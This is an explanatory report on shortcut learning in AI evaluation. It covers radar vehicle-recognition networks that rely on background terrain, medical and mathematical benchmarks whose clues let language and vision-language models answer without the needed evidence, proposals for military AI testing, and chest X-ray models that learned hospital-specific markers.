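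On MSTAR, the network scored 99.1 percent with whole images and 73.3 percent with only the background. The black square covered the central 96 by 96 pixels of an image 128 pixels wide, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. Shadows carry information about the vehicle, and the tip of a long one might extend into this frame. But accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.9 percent, with a smaller square of 64 pixels. If the network had relied mostly on shadows or bounced echoes, widening the square should have lowered accuracy more. A small network trained from scratch also scored 61.8 percent with the frame alone, against 80.6 percent with whole images, so the effect doesn't depend on a large pretrained model.

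The second dataset, ATRNet-STAR, was meant to replace MSTAR. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, spent nearly two years on it. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and trucks, at four depression angles from 15° to 60°. The five settings were a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this total includes each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and uses 97,375.

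The larger collection has the same weakness. With the vehicle removed, the network still scored 63.3 percent on the standard test, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing among 40 types. The position of the mask alone gave 5.2 percent, so it explains very little of the network's score.

Leakage between the training and test sets may explain more of the 63.3 percent score. The standard ATRNet-STAR test set is a random 30 percent of the collection. Images of one vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both sets. Shaya declines to make any new random splits for this reason, but the official split has the same problem. A network could score well on it by memorizing particular patches of ground, without learning where each type of vehicle tends to stand. Either way, the score comes from something other than the vehicle, but 63.3 percent probably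 overestimates how informative the background would be in newly collected images from the same sites.

### New scenes

ATRNet-STAR also has an official test for a change of scene. Developers train on the two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and test on the city, the factory and the woodland. Liu and colleagues tried ten recognition methods, which scored between 76.4 and 96.4 percent on the standard test but between 12.9 and 33.6 percent on the new scenes.

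The method that scored highest on the standard test, with 96.4 percent, scored only 19.5 percent on the new scenes, so developers choosing by the standard test would have chosen poorly. The best method on the new scenes, a network called HDANet, had scored 89.1 percent on the standard test. HDANet learns to outline the vehicle as well as identify it, which should help it separate the vehicle from its surroundings. Liu and colleagues suspected that interference from the background caused the sharp drop in accuracy across methods, and Shaya tested this with the masks.

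| Input (accuracy in percent) | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, the two training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, three new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | not applicable | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The whole-image network scored 96.8 percent on held-back images from the training scenes but 22.8 percent on the new scenes. A network that received only the area around the vehicle scored 30.8 percent on the new scenes and did better than the whole-image network in all three.

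An image without its background contains less information than the whole image, so a network that used the background sensibly should never do worse with the whole image. If the background had only become uninformative, a network that ignored it would have scored about the same with or without it. The eight-point gain from removing the background therefore means that the background was causing the whole-image network to make mistakes. The background-only results fit this explanation, since what a network learned from the ground gave 75.6 percent accuracy in the training scenes but was almost no help in other scenes.

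The experiment doesn't show how the background lowered accuracy. A network might associate a kind of ground with one vehicle and then report that vehicle wherever similar ground appears. Buildings and trees might also cause errors by producing strong echoes of a kind absent from the training images. Or the background might have interfered with training, because a network that can use the ground to tell images apart may learn less about the vehicles. Shaya trained the target-only network separately, so any of these could explain its advantage.

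Most of the accuracy loss remains when the background is masked. The target-only network's accuracy fell from 94.7 to 30.8 percent, a drop of 64 points, compared with 74 for whole images. This may be partly because the black mask left much of the ground in view. The visible square was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45 pixels, so about two-thirds of the square was typically not vehicle. The vehicles themselves also look different in the new scenes, because buildings and trees hide parts of them and echoes from tall objects can overlap theirs, so a model would still be brittle even if its developer removed the background shortcut completely.

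### A model pretrained on radar images

ConvNeXt had learned its basic features from photographs. A network pretrained on radar images might rely more on the vehicles. *SARATR-X* (2024) introduced a radar foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The model first learned to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images and was then trained to name vehicles. The paper reports high accuracy and good generalization across several datasets.

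Shaya repeated the controls with SARATR-X. On whole images it matched ConvNeXt almost exactly, scoring 99.1 percent on MSTAR and 91.3 percent on the standard ATRNet-STAR test. With the vehicle removed, it beat ConvNeXt by 5.9 and 4.2 points, and this held for every seed. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. This may be because SARATR-X was trained to fill in gaps in radar images, which are mostly terrain, but Shaya did not test this explanation.

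The foundation model also did poorly on the new scenes, scoring 16.8 percent on whole images and 26.1 percent on the target only. Removing the background helped it about as much as it helped ConvNeXt. Shaya gives little weight to ConvNeXt's lead on whole images, because Liu and colleagues had found the opposite order, with 19.5 percent for SARATR-X and 16.5 percent for ConvNeXt. The ranking seems to depend on the details of training. Shaya also tested only one foundation model, with one training recipe, and had to enlarge the images to fit it.

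In *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a newer radar model on 367,285 images. They taught it to describe each patch of an image the same way when the brightness or the radar's grainy noise changes. That should make the model more resistant to noise, but it doesn't break a link between a vehicle and the ground it stands on. They evaluated the model on the official ATRNet-STAR tests, including the change of scene.

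Their pretraining data overlap with that test. They include all 68,091 training images from ATRNet-STAR's random split, which divides the same 97,375 images as the scene-change split. The scene-change test set contains 77,791 of those images, so at least 48,507 of its images must have been in the pretraining data, although without labels. Wu and colleagues describe their pretraining data as isolated from the test sets, which is true for the random split but can't be true for the scene-change split. A good score on the scene-change test would therefore not show that the model can handle scenes absent from its pretraining data.

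### Whether the full model uses the clue

A high background-only score proves that the background contains a usable clue, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. On MSTAR, a network can score 98.5 percent from the area around the vehicle and 73.3 percent from the ground, so a network that scores 99.1 percent on whole images could be relying heavily on the ground or not at all. The same applies to the comparison of foundation models. Shaya showed that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else, which makes heavier reliance on the background likely but doesn't measure it.

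The test by Belloni and colleagues comes closer to measuring what the network uses, because they changed the images without retraining the network. Its weakness is the unnatural black area, which may itself lower accuracy. When Belloni and colleagues blacked out everything except the vehicle, their network scored 34 percent, whereas Shaya's scored 98.5 percent after training on similar images. The studies used different networks and masks, but much of the gap probably reflects whether the network was trained on masked images.

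Replacing the background avoids the black area. Geng and colleagues, whose work Shaya summarizes, put different clutter behind the vehicles in MSTAR test images, and accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent. These images resemble the conflict cases described earlier, because the vehicle may now stand on ground that the network associates with another vehicle type. This method is also flawed, because pasting can leave artificial edges.

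No single experiment settles how much a whole-image network relies on the ground, but the experiments have different weaknesses and their results agree. The evidence for MSTAR is strong, since several groups have found the effect over two decades with different methods. For ATRNet-STAR it comes mainly from a single-author paper by Shaya, though the code is public, so others can check the results. All 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR are civilian, so the same percentages may not apply to tanks and missile launchers. Armored vehicles with distinctive turrets might be easier to tell apart than similar cars, in which case a network might rely less on the ground.

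### Gaps in viewing angle

The standard MSTAR test changes the depression angle by only two degrees. The public release also has images from 30° and 45°, but the commonly used set includes them for only three of the ten vehicle types. ATRNet-STAR covers all 40 of its types at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, which let Shaya measure how much a larger change reduces accuracy.

Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three of these angles and tested each network at the remaining angles. Every network received 230 images of each vehicle, divided equally among its training angles. Without this fixed total, a network trained at three angles might have done better simply because it had three times as much data.

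Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57 percent at a gap of 15°, 39 percent at 30° and 26 percent at 45°. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent on held-back images from that angle. Training at more angles did not help when the total amount of data stayed the same. At a gap of 15°, the average was 57.9 percent for networks trained at one angle, 57.5 for two and 56.3 for three. Adding a more distant angle could lower accuracy. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0 percent at 45°, while one trained on images split between 15° and 30° scored 63.9 percent.

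The averages are a rough guide. Results at a gap of 15° ranged from about 37 to 73 percent, and the figure for 45° comes from only two combinations. Moving between 30° and 45° was fairly easy, but no network scored above 42 percent at 60°. Shaya suggests that shadows and other features of the image change fastest when the radar looks steeply down. Simple geometry supports this for layover, the shift of a vehicle's higher parts toward the radar because their echoes return sooner. But shadows change fastest at shallow angles. On flat ground, a vehicle's shadow shrinks from 3.7 times its height at 15° to 1.7 times at 30°, but only from 1.0 to 0.6 times between 45° and 60°.

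More training images from one angle may not help much when the test angle is very different. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt at 15° with almost three times as many images as Shaya used. Their network scored higher than Shaya's at 30° (63.2 percent against 54.6) but about the same at 60° (21.3 percent against 22.4).

These losses may not involve a shortcut, because a network can also fail if it was trained on vehicles seen from only one angle. But the networks in this experiment received whole images, and the ground also looks different from a new angle, so the figures may reflect both problems. The Air Force targeting trial mentioned earlier also involved a change of viewing angle.

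### Gaps in the reference library

Militaries usually have images of most vehicles from most angles, and rarely lack an angle for every vehicle at once. Enemy equipment is likely to have the most gaps. Shaya imitated these gaps by withholding images of ten of the 40 vehicle types from one angle. The other 30 had 115 images from each angle. The ten had 230 images from the first angle only, as in the earlier experiment, where no vehicle had images from the second. Any loss of accuracy on the ten compared with that experiment must therefore come from adding the second angle for the other vehicles. Shaya rotated the groups so that every vehicle type was in the group of ten once.

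| Training angle of the missing vehicles → test angle | Accuracy when no vehicle has images from the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing vehicles when the other 30 have them | Accuracy on the other 30 | Images of missing vehicles named as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

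Adding 60° images of most vehicles to the library made the network worse at recognizing the vehicles whose 60° images were still missing. In the last row, accuracy on those vehicles fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent. The network labeled almost nine in ten of their images as one of the 30 vehicles it had seen from 60°, compared with about 75 percent expected from random guessing. It had probably learned another shortcut. Because every 60° image in training showed one of those 30 vehicles, the network came to treat the general look of that angle as evidence for them. A 60° image of any other vehicle would then be a conflict case.

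The overall score can hide this. If ten of 40 vehicles were missing and each vehicle had the same number of test images, a network with the results in the last row would score about 54 percent overall. A user who tested it only on the other 30 vehicles would see 68.6 percent.

Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the published results show only which vehicle the network chose, not how confident it was. The network also had no option to answer "unknown". A system with that option, or one that withheld doubtful answers, might catch some of these errors. The experiment does show that a network can misidentify a vehicle missing from its library as one that is in it. An army could therefore report an enemy launcher as a familiar truck.

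Shaya's proposed safeguard uses the collection angle, which the radar operator already knows for every image. Software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The check has to include vehicles that the network did not name. When the library lacks images of a vehicle near that angle, the network usually names another vehicle that has plenty, so checking only the named vehicle would miss the gap.

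## Experiments that alter tests of language and vision-language models

Armed forces are also adopting general-purpose models that summarize reports, answer questions and describe pictures. Language models learn from very large amounts of text, and vision-language models also accept images. Because these models learn from far more than one set of vehicle pictures, they might depend less on the quirks of any one collection. Researchers have tested this much as they did with radar images, by removing or changing part of each test question and measuring the score again. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and mathematics because few public tests cover military work.

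### How writers' habits gave away the answers

The problem became well known in 2018 through a task called natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, the best-known collection of these sentence pairs, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false.

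Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It got 67 percent right, when it should have done no better than guessing. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 34 percent. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always giving the most common answer on six. On one of them, their model scored 86.6 percent when given only half of each problem, while the best published result for a model given both halves was 80.6 percent.

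The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a false sentence quickly, many used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose, such as running "to catch a stick", a phrase that appeared in the example that came with their instructions.

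Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into questions their simple classifier had answered correctly and questions it had not. The best of three full models scored 93 percent on the first group and 73 percent on the second. Its overall score of 86.5 percent therefore overstated its ability. But 73 percent is more than twice what guessing would give, so the model had learned more than the workers' habits.

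AI-written test questions can contain stronger clues to their answers than human-written ones. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. A classifier that saw only the new sentences scored between 86 and 96 percent on the AI-written collections, compared with 72 percent on the human-written one. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, typically to contradict a caption. Exam questions about military doctrine could contain similar clues if a language model wrote them.

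### Removing the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short description of a patient with at least one image, such as an X-ray. When they removed the images from the JAMA questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent. The small drop shows a problem with the test more than with the model, because a good doctor could also diagnose many patients from a full description.

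The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions for which clinicians agreed that a correct answer required the image. Guessing would score 20 percent, but GPT-5 scored 37.7 percent without the images. The researchers also replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that supported a different answer, which became the correct one.

| Accuracy in percent | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, no image | 40 questions, original image | 40 questions, swapped image |
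|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 83.3 | 51.7 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, scored 3.4 percent without images because it usually declined to answer. Declining was arguably the best response, although the scoring counted it as a failure.

Changing the answer options helped to locate the clue. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with answers to unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20 percent, exactly the score expected from guessing. If the patient descriptions had pointed to the right diagnosis, unrelated alternatives should have made it easier to pick, so the clue was probably in the original set of options. Wrong options may tend to resemble the right one, or the model may have seen the published questions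 during training. With images, the same change raised GPT-5's score to 90.9 percent, because the wrong answers were now easy to rule out. Reordering the options lowered its score without images by 5.7 points, but this difference is only ten questions and could be due to chance.

The questions with swapped images are conflict cases, because anything the model associates with the original question now points to a wrong answer. A model that ignored the image would have repeated its old answers and scored close to zero. GPT-5 scored 51.7 percent, so it often followed the new image, but much less reliably than the old one. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Counting how often a model repeated the old answer would help to distinguish trouble reading the new images from reliance on the old associations.

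Newer models show the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy with images. That figure isn't adjusted for lucky guesses, which matter a great deal on the one benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Guessing has less effect on a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, where GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 percent with images and about 44 percent without them. It therefore kept more than half of its advantage over the 20 percent expected from guessing.

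Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 microscopy questions, on which GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent with images. That score is not a fair estimate of its ability, because the procedure is too severe. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49 percent of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and all of those would be removed. The procedure also keeps every question whose wording misled all three models. Asadi and colleagues recommend the reduced test only for comparing the models used to create it.

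In their most striking experiment, they trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the training questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. As with the radar network that Shaya trained on backgrounds, this doesn't show that other models rely on the same clues.

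GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Testers who announce that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how well a model can score without it. In a related test that didn't mention the missing images, the models confidently described nonexistent images more than 60 percent of the time on average. A user whose image failed to upload might therefore still receive a detailed description.

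### Removing one object from the picture

The closest parallel to the masked radar images is *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked seven open vision-language models whether a particular object appeared in a photograph, then blacked out the object and asked again. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96 percent of the original photographs and 90 percent of the altered ones. But the black patch had the object's exact outline, so the model might have recognized its shape. When the researchers covered a whole rectangle around the object instead, the model answered "yes" for 74 percent of the photographs.

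Replacing the object with an unrelated one avoids leaving a telltale outline. The correct answer was then always "no", but six models still answered "yes" for between 27 and 63 percent of the photographs. The older LLaVA-1.5 did worst. Without an image, the models' accuracy fell nearly to chance, so they did use the picture, but they seem to have relied partly on the surrounding scene.

How much a model needs the image depends heavily on the test. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three recent models on a set of spatial tasks with the images removed. Scores on some tasks barely changed, while others fell by up to 60 points. On one task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored 100 percent without the images. *MMGist* (2026) found that five recent models answered 66.7 percent of the questions in a popular benchmark of diagrams from the text alone. It attributes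 this to questions whose wording leaves only one plausible answer and questions that ask for general knowledge a model already has.

### Rewording the question

In tests without images, researchers can keep all the information and change only the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 language models and four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. People checked about 1,250 of the rewordings and agreed that 92 to 98 percent of them had exactly the same meaning as the original questions.

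Average accuracy typically fell by no more than five points. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 94.0 to 89.7 percent on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. But gains on some questions partly offset losses on others. For some models, the result on the original wording differed from the usual result on the rewordings for more than 20 percent of questions. This shows that the models are unreliable, but it does not identify a shortcut, because a model that has only partly learned an answer may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to any clue in the test.

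Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *The Wording Effect*. They gave eight open models about 20 rewordings of each problem and counted a problem as solved only if the model got every version right. By that standard, Phi-4's score on GSM8K fell from 93.4 to 38.2 percent.

The standard is very strict. A model that answered each version correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 versions right only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Phi-4's errors are probably not independent, and the number of rewordings varied, but it could still have been highly accurate on a typical rewording. Some rewordings may also have been faulty, because another language model checked them and Thakur and colleagues did not measure whether people would agree with its judgments. In one of their examples, a problem about books on a shelf is reworded as a series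 of questions. The first asks how much thinner one book is than another, a fact the original problem had stated. Phi-4 replied, perhaps correctly, that it had too little information.

### Do scale and broad training cure the problem?

Many researchers expect such weaknesses to disappear as models get larger and their training gets broader. A model trained on images of tanks in thousands of settings should be less likely to associate them with sand. It may also have learned enough about the world to recognize when part of a question is irrelevant.

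An early result seemed to support this. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the first sentence from language-inference problems. Three models with broad pretraining (general training before learning a particular task) fell to about 35 percent, the score for always giving the most common answer. An older model without that pretraining still scored 45 percent. But the researchers removed the sentence only at test time. A model that gave the same answer whenever the first sentence was missing would also score about 35 percent, even if it relied on clues when both sentences were present.

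Recent mathematics tests provide stronger evidence. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic found that adding one irrelevant clause to a problem could cut accuracy by up to 65 percent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and also added irrelevant context, but accuracy collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model. The stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording.

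In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues scrambled competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to undo each change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 kept most of their accuracy, but some open models lost up to 54 percent of theirs on average.

Newer models usually do better in the other experiments too, if judged by their scores after the change rather than by how far those scores fell. GPT-4o's score did not fall when Gu and colleagues swapped the images, but it was only 36.7 percent to begin with. GPT-5's score fell by more than 30 points and was still ten points higher than GPT-4o's. In the experiment by Thakur and colleagues, the strongest models solved about 38 percent of the GSM8K problems in every wording, while the weakest solved less than 3 percent.

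However, scaling up a model does not remove clues from a test, and a more knowledgeable model may be better at using them. This would explain why models can become more robust to rewording and still answer many image questions without the image. Broad training also does not help equally with every kind of data. A radar foundation model, for example, performed poorly on new scenes.

Training aimed at the fault can help more directly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten models to decline when an image was blank or did not match the question. Their rates of unsupported answers fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. The training used blank and mismatched images much like those in the test, so it may work less well when an image is relevant but misleading.

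### Telling a shortcut from a harder question

A lower score after a change to a test may only mean that the new questions are harder. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the above", and the scores of 28 language models fell by 30 to 50 percent. In an earlier study of students, average scores fell by about a third, from 61 to 42 percent, when "None of the above" was the correct answer. Much of the models' loss may therefore reflect harder questions rather than a reliance on picking familiar answers.

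The change can also make a question ambiguous. One of the original questions asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the answer is "fetus". Without that option, "embryo" is a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such cases, but they relied mainly on GPT-4o to find them, and its judgments matched human judgments on only 72 percent of a sample.

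Giving both versions to people is the most direct check of whether the altered one is harder. If people do equally well on both and the model does not, difficulty is a poor explanation for the difference in the model's scores. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) recommends this check for altered mathematics problems that every method gets wrong, since the problems may be unclear.

Another check is to make a second change that differs from the first only in the suspected cause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) does this for irrelevant clauses. In an invented example, a problem asks how many crates 12 trucks carry if each holds eight. One version adds that five of the trucks are older than the rest, and another adds that the convoy is on Route 5. Both additions contain the same number and are about equally long. If only the first lowers accuracy,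 the model is probably treating the five older trucks as part of the calculation, because an extra number or a longer text would have affected both versions.

Testers should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. In the experiment by Golikov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 lost accuracy mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. A refusal still leaves an operator without an answer, but developers would fix it differently than they would fix a model that misunderstood the problem.

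Results from removing the answer options are similarly hard to interpret. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical questions with and without options, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent without them. The drop shows that the multiple-choice score is a poor estimate of accuracy on open questions, but it does not prove that the models used improper clues, because recalling an answer is harder than recognizing one. The gap between smaller and larger models was also wider without the options.

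A model that scores well when shown only part of a question may be reasoning its way to the answer rather than exploiting a flaw in the test. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models only the answer options. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on a test of school science. The models' written reasoning suggested that they often inferred the missing question. When they tried this on the science test, their guess matched the real question 83 percent of the time if they chose the right answer and 9 percent if they chose a wrong one. However, the models may have remembered some questions from training, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they chose their answers.

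Other successes did come from flaws in the questions. The options for one question about reactions that give off heat were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the clue disappeared and the model chose wrongly.

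### What testers of military systems say is missing

The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI excludes generative models, but people who work on defense testing have proposed their own methods. O'Brien (2025), a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, argues in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* that academic and commercial tests of language models fall short of the Pentagon's standards for designing experiments. The article surveys earlier research and reports no new measurements.

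O'Brien focuses on systems that answer questions from a fixed set of documents. Testers should write their own questions, because public benchmarks may be in a model's training data. They should change one thing at a time, for example by asking the same question with and without a typing error. They should also include questions that rest on a false assumption and questions that the documents cannot answer, to see whether the system responds that it cannot answer. Like the tests without images, questions that the documents cannot answer lack the evidence needed for a correct answer.

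O'Brien also warns against relying on another language model to grade complex answers, because the grader makes its own errors. A panel of experts would be slower but more trustworthy.

*The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, by Jensen and Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the military has a more basic problem: too few benchmarks for its own work, such as planning and logistics. A simple search of a public archive of research papers found that the number on benchmarks for language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent concerned defense, and most of those covered cyberattacks or biological threats. These counts don't measure how well any model would perform a military task, and a public archive would not include classified tests.

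They propose a shared collection of military benchmarks, realistic test environments and studies that compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. Those comparisons would measure whether a system is useful, which benchmark accuracy does not. But more realistic subject matter would not by itself prevent shortcuts. If the same few officers wrote all the scenarios, their habits could give away the preferred answers, as the SNLI workers' habits did. A study of usefulness could also mislead if its scenarios shared clues absent from real operations.

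## Studies that compare benchmark accuracy with accuracy at new sites

In external validation, an evaluator freezes a finished model, tests it on data that other people gathered at another site, and compares the result with its score on held-back data from the original site. In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly altered the test themselves, by masking vehicles or rewriting questions. The radar test that moved vehicles from open ground to a city, a factory and woodland was similar to external validation, except that one team collected all the images.

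The best public evidence comes from medicine, because many hospitals examine patients for the same diseases with different equipment, and researchers publish the results. They usually measure a model by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't rise merely because nearly everyone in the test is healthy.

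### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

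| Source of training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other large source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | not applicable | 0.815 |

All five external scores were lower than the internal ones, and three of the differences were too large to attribute to chance. The other two came from testing the single-source networks on the Indiana images. Only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

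The 0.931 scored by the network trained on both sources is misleading, because its large advantage over the networks trained on one source appeared only when the test mixed images from both. On Mount Sinai images alone it scored 0.805, and on NIH images alone 0.733, about the same as those networks. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images, so most of the sick patients in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scores 0.861 on the mixed test.

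A network can easily learn to tell the hospitals apart. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, it recognized 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would probably not have been enough, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image pointed to NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. (A network of this kind mixes information from neighboring regions, so the clues may be less widespread than that count suggests.)

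As with the background-only radar tests, the ability to recognize a hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network relied on that ability. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, each of the two large sources supplied half the patients, and 5 percent of all patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the patients with pneumonia were split between the sources.

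| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help the network, and it did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose by up to 16 points while the Indiana score did not rise at all. This pattern shows that the network used a shortcut, not just that its accuracy fell. The Indiana scores appear to drop, but their 95 percent intervals are wide, at 0.55 to 0.73 for the first row and 0.65 to 0.82 for the middle one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the shortcut inflated the internal score than that it made diagnosis worse elsewhere.

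The size of the drop can also mislead a buyer comparing models. In the first table, the AUC of the network trained on both sources fell the most in Indiana but was still the highest there, although with 39 cases its lead could be luck. The AUC also understates how much worse the system would have seemed to a doctor. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each test so that the network would catch at least 95 percent of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it cleared 71 percent of the patients without pneumonia in the internal test, but only 23 percent in Indiana.

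Building a model for a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

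### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way on similar data. Their 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and their 112,120 negative images from NIH. The two classes came from different sources, as in the contractor's first tank pictures.

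The networks did well on held-back images from this collection but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer accidental clues because the positives and negatives came from one region. Those networks also scored high on images from their own collection but low on the other one. The Spanish positives and negatives still came from separate archives, compiled over different periods.

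A drop like this can have less worrying explanations, and the researchers tested some of them. They tried simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning accidental clues, but their performance fell as much. The two collections may also have defined the disease differently. Journals tend to print X-rays in which the disease is visible, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

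They then changed the suspected clues directly. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps changed the odds for the negative image more than the marker swap did, and none did so for the positive image. In another negative image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These results show that the network used shortcuts, but they describe individual images, so they don't measure how many of its answers depended on markers or shoulder position.

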